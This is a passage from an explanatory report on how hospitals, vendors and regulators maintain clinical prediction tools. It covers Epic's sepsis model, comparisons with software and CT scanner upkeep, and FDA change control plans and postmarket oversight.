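Staff also have to know when a tool changes. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which an updated tool gives a different answer for the same data and its users cannot tell why. Clinicians learn over time which scores to worry about, and an update can make that experience misleading without their noticing. After the −0.5 correction, for example, a patient whose predicted risk was 20% on Monday might have a predicted risk of 13% on Tuesday from the same data. A nurse who did not know about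 the correction could reasonably think the patient was getting better.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that hospitals set limits in advance and tell users when a change in a tool's outputs, in its results for a group of patients or in the meaning of its score exceeds them. They oppose both telling users nothing and reporting every change, since busy staff would soon ignore constant notices. Approval rules are too coarse for deciding which changes to report. Under the European Union's AI Act, a change that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment needs no new assessment, even though it may alter how a doctor should read the score. The proposal is theoretical, and how well it would work on a ward is not yet known.

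The American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk calculator about twice a year. According to Davis and colleagues, the College uses a banner on the calculator to tell surgeons about recent updates, warn them that predictions may look different and ask them to report concerns. Users would need a fuller explanation after a major revision or when a suspended tool returns.

### Suspension and retirement

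Net benefit gives one clear criterion for suspending a tool. It is positive only if the tool's PPV is higher than the risk at which staff act. If staff act at a 10% risk but fewer than 10% of flagged patients go on to have the event, the hospital would do better, by its own standard, with no alerts. Before suspending the tool, the hospital must check that PPV has not fallen because treatment is preventing the events.

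A hospital should also suspend a tool, or return to an earlier version, when an important input has failed and nobody knows how wrong the predictions are. The reason to do so is strongest when a missed patient could die within hours and staff have come to rely on the alerts. The decision is harder when a tool has become less accurate for one demographic group than for others. Davis and colleagues raise this problem and say there is no guidance on when it justifies a pause.

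A hospital can suspend a tool for only some patients. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model still worked about as well as before among its original patients, so the hospital could have withdrawn it from only the new ones. During a suspension, staff need to know that the alerts have stopped and what to do instead. The software can keep making predictions without showing them to anyone. As with a hold-out group, the patients' outcomes are useful for recalibrating or retraining the model.

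Retiring a tool is the right choice when no available update restores acceptable performance, or when a trial finds that the tool does not help patients. It can also be right when a tool is still accurate but no longer useful, for instance because everyone at high risk now gets the treatment anyway. A hospital that sees only 40 of the predicted events a year may be unable to tell whether its tool works, let alone retrain it. If it cannot pool data with other hospitals or rely on the vendor to do so, it has a good reason to stop using the tool even if it has not visibly failed.

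## Can prediction tools be sold and maintained like software?

Most prediction tools already reach hospitals as software. A vendor adds a model to its records system, and the hospital's IT staff switch it on. Hospitals and vendors have decades of practice in dividing up software maintenance, but the same arrangement may not keep a model accurate.

### How hospitals buy software

A hospital rarely owns the software it runs. It pays for a licence, usually with a yearly maintenance fee, or for a subscription that covers both. The vendor keeps the source code, issues new releases on a schedule and sends patches for urgent faults between them. The hospital tries each release on a test copy, checks that the laboratory and pharmacy systems still connect, and picks a date to install it. Vendors support a release for a limited period, after which customers must upgrade or go without fixes. In the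 contract, the vendor typically promises that the software will work as its documentation describes, and disclaims responsibility for the clinical decisions staff make with it.

This arrangement covers all five duties of curation, but a prediction tool makes each of them harder.

| Duty | Ordinary hospital software | Added difficulty with a prediction tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detect decline | Users report faults, and the vendor's logs record crashes | Predictions can become wrong without a crash, and the hospital holds the outcomes |
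| Repair | The vendor writes one patch for everybody | The right repair may differ between hospitals |
| Authorise | The vendor tests the release, and the hospital tests it again and sets the date | Somebody must also test accuracy on local patients |
| End use | The vendor ends support for old versions | A version may do harm while the vendor still supports it |
| Pay | The customer pays a licence or subscription fee | The fee does not cover the hospital's own monitoring |

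### What the comparison gets right

Copying software costs almost nothing, so a vendor can correct a model once and send the correction to every customer within days. Engineers also know how to change software often without breaking it. *Medical machine learning operations* (de Almeida, Messiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, continuous integration and continuous deployment. Developers merge small changes frequently, automatic tests check each one, and colleagues review the code before release. Version numbers and rollback are also routine, though few hospitals have them for their models.

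Many failures of prediction tools are also ordinary software faults. Vendors' support desks deal every day with problems like the late and missing data in Kopanitsa's four systems, or a data field that becomes disconnected after an upgrade.

de Almeida and colleagues want hospitals to borrow these habits for radiology models, but they add three things that ordinary software does not need: automatic checks on incoming data, continuous monitoring of accuracy, and sometimes automatic retraining. They found no commercial product in their field that validates itself continuously. Hospitals are not ready to fill the gap, either. In a survey of 34 medical centres that they cite, 73% wanted to deploy AI but only 16% had policies for governing it.

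### Unchanged code, worse predictions

Suppose a vendor's automatic test runs a model on an invented patient and checks that the predicted risk is 20%. The test will pass every year because the model's weights stay the same, even if real patients like this one now have a risk of 10%. The VA score's PPV fell by four points while its weights were unchanged. A typical support contract would not have helped, since the software was running and its output matched the documentation.

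A new release can also improve a tool on average but make it worse at one hospital. Suppose a vendor's customers averaged 400 events per 10,000 patients when the vendor developed its model, and now average 300. The vendor recalibrates the model to predict 300 events instead of 400, and the average customer's O:E returns from 0.75 to 1. But at a hospital with similar patients where the event rate never fell, the upgrade raises O:E from 1 to 1.33. If staff there act on predicted risks of 10% or more, patients whose old predicted risk was between 10% and about 13% lose their alerts, although they are as ill as before.

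The vendor's own tests on pooled data would show only the improvement. Rolling back would help the one hospital, but vendors dislike keeping customers on different versions because each old version costs money to support.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic distributes its sepsis prediction model, the Epic Sepsis Model, as a feature of its software. The company began developing predictive models in 2014 and released this one in 2018. According to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it did not charge for the model. The article also summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. The money came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017 and also rewarded other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the programme was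 voluntary and that hospitals could meet the programme's sepsis requirement with another vendor's model or one of their own.

A hospital that already ran Epic's records system, though, would have had to buy a rival model and maintain another connection. Because Epic's model was free, a dissatisfied hospital also couldn't withhold a fee, which is one of the usual safeguards in the software trade.

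The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression with fixed weights. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, it was partly trained to predict what doctors had already noticed.

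Researchers at Michigan published the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It caught only 183 cases in which staff had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

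Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This defence is weak. The model already missed two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed even more. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also replied, in MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), that hospitals have to tune the model before using it and that their administrators can see the full formula. This is a fairer reply, but it means the customer was responsible for making the product work. Some hospitals told STAT that they saw benefits after refining the model, which took at least a year. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong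 on its own definition of sepsis, but he thought that definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

Later studies showed that the accuracy of the same weights could vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of nine hospitals in which the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

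The model's measured accuracy also depended on when the counted predictions were made. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 Michigan inpatients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted every prediction during the stay. Patel and colleagues report that it did so 62% of the time (an AUROC of 0.62) in the same evaluation for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. A vendor and a customer could therefore both measure the same software honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether to buy it.

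Patel and colleagues pooled the independent studies of several Epic tools. The table compares them with the figures in Epic's documentation.

| Epic tool | AUROC according to Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

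The vendor's figures were not always too optimistic, since the deterioration score performed about as well as claimed. Some of the gaps come from differences between patients. For example, two of the three end-of-life studies included only people with cancer, whose risks are harder to tell apart than those of a general population. But a hospital could not have known from the documentation which of these tools would perform worse than claimed.

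### Alerts during the pandemic

The sepsis model's worst known episode in use occurred without a change to the software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems around the time of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day. The share of inpatients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

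Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts to only 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, which kept rising and reached 1,504 a day two weeks later.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But even a correct alert could mislead, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Hospital employees detected the problem and stopped the tool. The vendor would not have found the problem by monitoring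 its usual signs of trouble, such as crashes and error messages.

### The second version

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to November. A new model can be copied to customers quickly, but developing this one took at least a year and a half by either date.

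The new version uses decision trees, predicts the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital train it on its own patients. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions at four health systems, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the first version's PPV was between 7% and 14%, about half that of the new version.

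It also seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. The typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order.

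In their silent test, the model scored nearly 200,000 hospital visits from March to August 2024 without showing anyone the results. Accuracy depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition behind American quality reporting, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for a definition meant for public health surveillance. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but staff would have had to assess nearly nine patients for each true case. They found no sign of drift, though less than six months is a short time to look for it.

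Serious weaknesses remain. Wong and colleagues could count a case only if the patient eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so their figures leave out any case that both the model and the doctors missed. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that define a case. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch. At Michigan, Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

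It is still unclear whether either version saves lives. In 2021, Epic cited reports from customers, including reductions in sepsis deaths of 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale. Such reductions are hard to attribute to the alert itself, because hospitals often train staff and change their treatment routines when they switch on a sepsis alert.

Epic responded to Patel and colleagues' review in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model adapts to each site. This is true, but many customers had not upgraded. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic counted 125 organisations on the first version and 78 on the second in May 2025. The second, better version had been available for well over two years by then. A software vendor that found a serious fault in an old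 release would normally press customers to upgrade and set a date for ending support.

### When every hospital has its own copy

Local training may be one reason for the slow move. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's design, list of inputs and training settings. The hospital group then had to match each input to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 past visits. A small hospital may have nobody who can do this data science work.

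Local training also undermines the main attraction of software. If 78 organisations each train the model, there may be 78 sets of weights in use, and Epic cannot correct them all with one patch. A study of Emory's copy reveals little about Michigan's. Every site in the 2026 study had tuned its model first, so Wong and colleagues could not determine how well the model works without tuning. Local training is still the better choice, because a single set of weights performed so badly across hospitals. But the vendor then supplies something closer to a method for building a model than a finished one, and each hospital needs to test the model it has made.

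Many vendors don't allow even this much. Davis and colleagues warned in 2022 that licences may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain a proprietary tool, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for a hospital to attempt other repairs. Vendors have some good reasons to forbid changes. They cannot easily support a product that customers have altered, and a hospital with 40 events a year could well make a model worse by refitting it.

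But the ban leaves the hospital with only bad options when it sees that predicted risks are twice as high as they should be, even if it knows the correction. It can use the wrong predictions, work around them with a new threshold, or switch the tool off until the next release. Davis and colleagues note that local drift has already forced hospitals to deactivate proprietary tools. They want vendors to relax these restrictions, publish their maintenance plans and give updates to all customers. A ban on retraining is much easier to justify than a ban on correcting the output, because correction needs little data and leaves the vendor's model unchanged.

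### Updates on a schedule

Some owners update their models without waiting for complaints. The American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk calculator twice a year using outcomes that hospitals submit to its national registry. This works because one organisation owns the model, receives the outcomes and can change the calculator for everyone at once. Epic only partly had the first two advantages because its customers' outcomes stayed in their own systems.

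Davis and colleagues think such updates reduce the need for local repair but do not remove it. A national update corrects the average, which can still be wrong for an individual hospital, such as the one in the example whose event rate never fell. The average is suitable for comparing hospitals, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs a risk estimate that is right for their own hospital. A sudden change just after a release can also go uncorrected for six months or more.

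QRISK, the British heart-risk score, has had three versions, published in 2007, 2008 and 2017. Its developers updated the second version every year with newer records from general practices. They also published the code so that suppliers of records systems could build the score into their products.

In 2016, Britain's medicines and devices regulator warned that the QRISK2 calculator in TPP's SystmOne, a records system widely used by English family doctors, had miscalculated some patients' risks, in some cases as far back as 2009. The error was in TPP's software rather than the published formula, and the yearly updates had not exposed it. Doctors had to reassess patients who might have been taking statins unnecessarily or going without statins they needed.

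This was a software fault, and software methods were the right remedy. The supplier could correct the code centrally, and a standard set of test patients with known answers would probably have caught the error before release. The error also shows that somebody has to check each place where a model runs, as well as the model itself.

### What open publication solves

Publishing a model removes the licensing problem. Anyone can test it, recalibrate it or compare it with a rival, and a hospital can keep using it if the developers lose interest. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more open models that outsiders could easily check and hospitals could switch off if they proved useless.

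Adibi, Harvard and Sadatsafavi (2022) point out in *Programmable Interface for Statistical & Simulation Models (PRISM)* that hardly anyone except the developers can judge a complex model from its code, and that users often struggle to get the code running at all. They propose hosting models on a central server. A hospital's software sends a patient's measurements to the server and receives the prediction, so the hospital doesn't have to install anything. People who can't read code can then try different inputs and see what the model predicts.

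Central hosting would have prevented the SystmOne error if the fault lay in the calculation, but not if the supplier had sent the wrong inputs. It also makes updates easy because the developers change only one copy. Adibi and colleagues hope hospitals will eventually be able to run several models on live data and keep whichever predicts best for their own patients. But a change on the server reaches every user at the same time, so a hospital needs advance notice and a way to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Sending patients' data outside the hospital also creates a privacy risk, and the service stops if the connection fails.

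Publishing a model also earns nobody any money. The developers' grant has usually ended by the time an open model begins to drift, and no customer has a contract that obliges the developers to respond.

### Disclosure rules and the device exemption

American regulation has tended to treat these tools as information for doctors. Since January 2025, a federal rule has applied to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified records systems, the kind most American hospitals use. It requires a standard description of each tool, including its inputs, its intended use, how the developer tested it, and how often it is monitored and updated. This would have been useful to a hospital considering the first Epic model. However, the rule only requires developers to describe their maintenance, not to do any. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements, so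 a hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in its contract.

Whether a tool also counts as a medical device depends on the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To be exempt, decision-support software must display or analyse medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software (McNair and Price, 2019, *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still step in if serious harm is reasonably likely.

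A published point score easily fits the exemption because a doctor can see each input and add up the points. A sepsis model with 66 inputs and hundreds of decision trees fits poorly, because a nurse who gets an alert has little time to review it and could not retrace the calculation. The FDA's 2022 guidance gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. The main change loosens the policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The professional must still be able to review the reasoning, so the change helps transparent tools much more than opaque ones.

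Vendors differ on whether their prediction tools need FDA clearance. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic released its sepsis models without clearance, while Bayesian Health obtained it for a competing tool. Two hospitals can therefore use tools with the same purpose when the FDA has examined only one of them.

The FDA has also piloted a form of oversight closer to the way customers choose software. Its Pre-Cert programme, which McNair and Price describe, would have assessed developers' working methods, given trusted developers a quicker review, and then checked how their products performed in use. This would have suited products that change every few months. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to go further.

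Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however clearly it shows how it reached its results, so makers of imaging tools have always had to follow the device rules.

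## Can they be treated like imaging devices?

CT scanners drift, as prediction tools do. As a scanner's X-ray tube wears out and its detectors age, the numbers behind its images slowly shift, while the images still look fine. Hospitals have long experience of checking machines whose output looks plausible even when it is wrong. Unlike most software, a scanner comes with a schedule of tests and a specialist responsible for them.

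### The life of a scanner

A scanner's maker obtains FDA authorisation before selling it. The hospital usually also buys a service contract, commonly for around a tenth of the purchase price each year. Before the hospital scans its first patient, a medical physicist, a specialist in radiation and image quality, tests whether the machine meets its specification and records baseline figures for later comparison.

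After that, staff regularly scan a phantom, a test object of known properties. The simplest is a container of water. A CT image consists of CT numbers, which express how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays:

CT number = 1000 × (*μ* − *μ*_water) / *μ*_water

Here *μ* is the absorption of the material and *μ*_water is that of water. By definition, water has a CT number of zero in every hospital and every year. The American College of Radiology (ACR) accepts readings for water within 7 units of zero. If the scanner reads 9, staff recalibrate it or call the service engineer. The physicist repeats a fuller set of tests every year and after a major repair, such as a new X-ray tube.

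Outsiders check that all this happens. The ACR accredits imaging centres for three years at a time, after reviewing their phantom scans and a sample of patients' images. Since 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, has paid for CT and MRI scans at clinics outside hospitals only if the clinic is accredited. Since 2017, it has also paid 15% less for many scans on CT scanners that do not meet a dose-safety standard, which encourages providers to replace old machines.

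| Duty | Who holds it for a scanner |
|---|---|
| Detect decline | Hospital staff with a phantom, and the physicist every year |
| Repair | The maker's engineer, or an independent service company |
| Authorise | The FDA for changes to the design, and the physicist for a return to use after a major repair |
| End use | The hospital, under pressure from accreditors, Medicare and the maker's withdrawal of spare parts |
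| Pay | The hospital, out of the fees it earns from scans |

Comparing prediction tools to imaging devices is appealing mainly because it is clear who is responsible for noticing when a scanner goes wrong.

### What carries over

The physicist's role is the most valuable part to copy. The hospital employs or hires the physicist, who judges scanners independently of the maker and can keep one out of use. A hospital could appoint somebody with the same standing to test each prediction tool before launch and read the control charts, with the authority to switch off the alerts. This job would be harder than the physicist's because one set of tests works for every CT scanner, while each prediction tool has its own outcome, and somebody has to decide how to count it.

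Acceptance testing also carries over well. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run AI models on medical images. Every model needs a label that states its intended patients, its performance in subgroups, its known failures and the date of its last validation. The model then runs silently before any clinician sees its results. An audit found one model whose label named the wrong type of scan and several with missing weights. Clinicians had not been shown results from any of these models.

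The platform also handles missing data better than many prediction tools. Over nearly seven weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, it started 607 analyses of heart X-ray videos, and 92 failed. All 92 failed because the files contained no images of the kind the model needed, so the software did not run the model and recorded the reason. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, still produces a score when the blood count is missing.

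Kadoury and colleagues reported on their own platform, and some have stakes in imaging companies. They measured whether the system ran and how well its models ranked patients, but not outcomes. Of the clinicians' ratings, 78% were positive, but Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings covered only 15% of reports and that clinicians look more often at cases where they disagree with the model.

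### Why there is no phantom for a patient population

CT scanners can be calibrated against water because its absorption of X-rays doesn't change from year to year. Clinical prediction tools have no such fixed reference. No patient has a 20% risk of sepsis by definition, and the risk for patients with the same measurements changes when treatment improves or a new virus arrives.

The nearest substitute is a stored test set, made up of records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. But a fixed model always gives the same predictions for the same records. If a hospital had stored its records of heart operations from 2001 and run EuroSCORE on them every year, the O:E would never have changed, even though it halved among the patients having surgery over that time. The test would have shown that the software still calculated correctly, but not whether its predictions were accurate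 for current patients.

A failed test is more informative, because it means something in the software has changed. A hospital can extend the test to the data connections by creating a fictional patient in the live record system and sending the patient's blood results through the ordinary laboratory connection. If a data field has been disconnected or a unit has changed, the score will be wrong. This is a fair equivalent of the water phantom and is cheap enough to run daily, but it tests only the software and its data connections.

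Replacing the stored records with those of last year's patients would bring the test up to date, but it would also turn the test into ordinary monitoring, with all the problems of waiting for outcomes. A small hospital may need years to learn that its tool's predictions are off by a quarter, whereas a physicist can learn from one scan that the CT number of water is off by 9 Hounsfield units.

A second difference is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome against which the hospital will later judge it, because the tool forecasts something that staff are trying to prevent. A scanner shows what is there now. Scanning a phantom does not change it, and a radiologist can compare a patient's image with a biopsy.

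Even in imaging, testing a device on a phantom cannot establish whether patients get the right diagnosis. American law therefore requires more than phantom tests for mammography. Since the 1990s, clinics have had to follow up women with suspicious mammograms and compare each radiologist's findings with the pathology results. This audit is a better model for curation than the water phantom, and like curation, it requires patients' outcomes.

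### Authorisation in the United States

Medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. In the 510(k) process, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA), for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. CT scanners normally go through 510(k), as do most AI-enabled devices. The FDA has authorised well over a thousand AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Prediction tools that don't qualify for the decision-support exemption can take the same routes. In 2024, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool that estimates the risk of sepsis.

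Authorisation applies to the device as the maker described it. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally needs to file a new submission, which takes months. That delay is tolerable for a scanner whose design changes every few years, but it is a serious obstacle for a model that may need recalibrating twice a year, because patients would keep getting the old model's wrong predictions until the new version was authorised.

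### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can avoid this. The maker lists future changes when it first applies, and the FDA authorises the list together with the device. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020. Congress did not expressly allow them until December 2022.

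FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy in the reissue. A predetermined change control plan has three parts.

The first describes the changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). "We will improve the model as data become available" would not meet this standard. The maker must say whether software or people will carry out each change, how often, and whether it will reach every customer or only certain hospitals.

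The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test patients separate from training patients
- which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining
- which measures the new version must meet, with pass marks fixed in advance
- how the update will reach users, how the maker will monitor it, and when it will go back to the old version.

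If a new version fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and keep the old version in use. The earlier text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that makers compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against decline over successive approvals. It also recommends that makers explain how newer data will replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients and care. A maker that followed this advice could not keep using the same stored test set indefinitely.

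The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against particular groups. It has to cover the changes together as well as individually, because two changes that are harmless alone can interfere with each other.

### One permitted change and one excluded change

One of the guidance's six invented examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but figures for the tool in the earlier example of 10,000 patients can fill them in.

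That tool caught 200 of 400 events, a sensitivity of 50%, and raised 800 false alarms. Suppose its plan allows retraining if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity drops by no more than 5 percentage points. The maker retrains the model, which in tests catches 49% of events and raises 600 false alarms per 10,000 patients, so PPV rises from 20% to nearly 25%.

Whether the maker may release this version depends on how many patients it tested. The margin of error on a sensitivity of 49% is:

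1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of events in the test set. With 400 events the margin is 4.9 points, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 44.1%, which is below the limit of 45%. The version fails. With 800 events the margin is 3.5 points, the lower end is 45.5%, and it passes. The maker can then install the update without a new submission, as long as it documents the change and tells users. It needs about 20,000 patients for this one test, none of whom it used for training.

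Suppose the maker wants to offer the same tool for a healthier group outside its authorised use, in which 1% of patients have the event instead of 4%. Even if the tool has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in this group, the maker needs a new submission, because a PCCP must keep a device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, feeding-tube software that turns out to detect collapsed lungs equally well cannot add that function under its PCCP.

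The strictness is reasonable because at an event rate of 1%, the tool's PPV would be under 6%, and staff would review more than 17 patients for each true case instead of 5. Something similar happened with Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model.

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer), so the maker needs a new submission. The same could easily happen with a sepsis tool if its plan specified the Sepsis-3 definition and the maker later tested the tool against billing codes. A maker that makes such a change without a new submission is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

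A large gap in PCCPs is that they allow a maker to repair its tool but do not require it to. The FDA states that a maker who chooses not to carry out a planned change has not departed from the plan. A hospital that sees its O:E fall to 0.6 therefore cannot use the plan to demand a recalibration, even if the plan clearly describes one. A plan also cannot cover problems that nobody foresaw. The hospitals whose sepsis alerts surged in spring 2020 needed a response to COVID-19 within weeks, and no plan written in 2018 would have named that disease.

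### When the hospital recalibrates

The guidance is written for makers, so it doesn't cover what happens when a hospital corrects a tool itself. That seems to depend on how the hospital makes the correction.

If the maker's instructions let customers choose a threshold within a stated range, a hospital that does so is using the device as authorised. The maker's plan can also include local recalibration, since the FDA allows changes that apply only at certain sites. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains its model for particular hospitals and installs the new version only there. A prediction tool's plan could allow similar local changes to the intercept and slope. The hospital would supply its recent outcomes, and the maker would calculate the correction and test it on later patients.

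The rules are harder to apply when a hospital has no such plan to rely on and corrects the tool's predictions itself before they reach the ward. American rules treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's obligations. Subtracting 0.5 from the logit of every prediction leaves the vendor's model unchanged but can remove hundreds of alerts, so it is unclear whether this counts as a significant change. The FDA has not generally taken action against hospitals for software that they use only on their own patients, but that does not remove the legal risk.

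The maker of a CT scanner expects its reading for water to drift and supplies a calibration routine that hospital staff can run within set limits. Nobody considers this remanufacturing. The maker of a prediction tool could sensibly do the same by building in a recalibration function and asking the FDA to authorise it with the device. The function might accept only an intercept between −1 and 1 and require at least 100 recent events. A small hospital would take years to collect that many events, but it should not recalibrate on fewer without help.

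### What American makers must do after the sale

The FDA's traditional system for monitoring devices relies on reports of accidents. Hospitals must tell both the FDA and the maker when a device may have caused a death, and must tell the maker when it may have caused a serious injury. This works when a tube overheats or a table collapses, because staff can see that the device failed. But when a drifting prediction tool gives a septic patient a score of 12 instead of 30, the patient's decline looks like the normal course of sepsis, so no one thinks to report the software.

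In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) notes that the FDA can also use Section 522 of the federal device law to require a maker to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. Coleman would reserve closer inspection for AI devices whose outputs have given objective grounds for concern. That would save effort, but such grounds will emerge only if somebody is already monitoring the tool.

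In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of broader guidance on the whole life of AI-enabled devices. According to the FDA, it covers design, development, deployment, maintenance and the documents that makers should submit. Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency particularly wanted comments on its approach to performance monitoring. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 it moved the guidance up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until the FDA finishes it, makers have only the draft to follow, and the final version will still only recommend what they should do.

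The agency has also begun asking more basic questions. In September 2025 it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Abram, 2025, *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Most prediction tools are not generative, but the paper deals with a problem they share, which is that nobody can fully test them before sale.

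Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the central proposal, under which the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if robust monitoring followed. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift. The FDA asks how to divide this work among makers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies. It also asks how a maker should detect changes in a general-purpose model that it rents from another company, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with ordinary risk models.

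This exchange protects patients only if the monitoring works. If the FDA let a sepsis tool onto the market with weaker evidence and relied on hospitals with 40 cases a year to find its faults, patients would face more uncertainty without the protection that monitoring is meant to provide. Makers would have to pool outcomes from many customers, and the FDA would need the power to act on the results. Arnold & Porter note that the paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for its ideas.

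The paper is not even draft guidance. It contains 26 questions, by Lenz's count (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took years to turn into guidance.

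### Makers and hospitals in Europe and Britain

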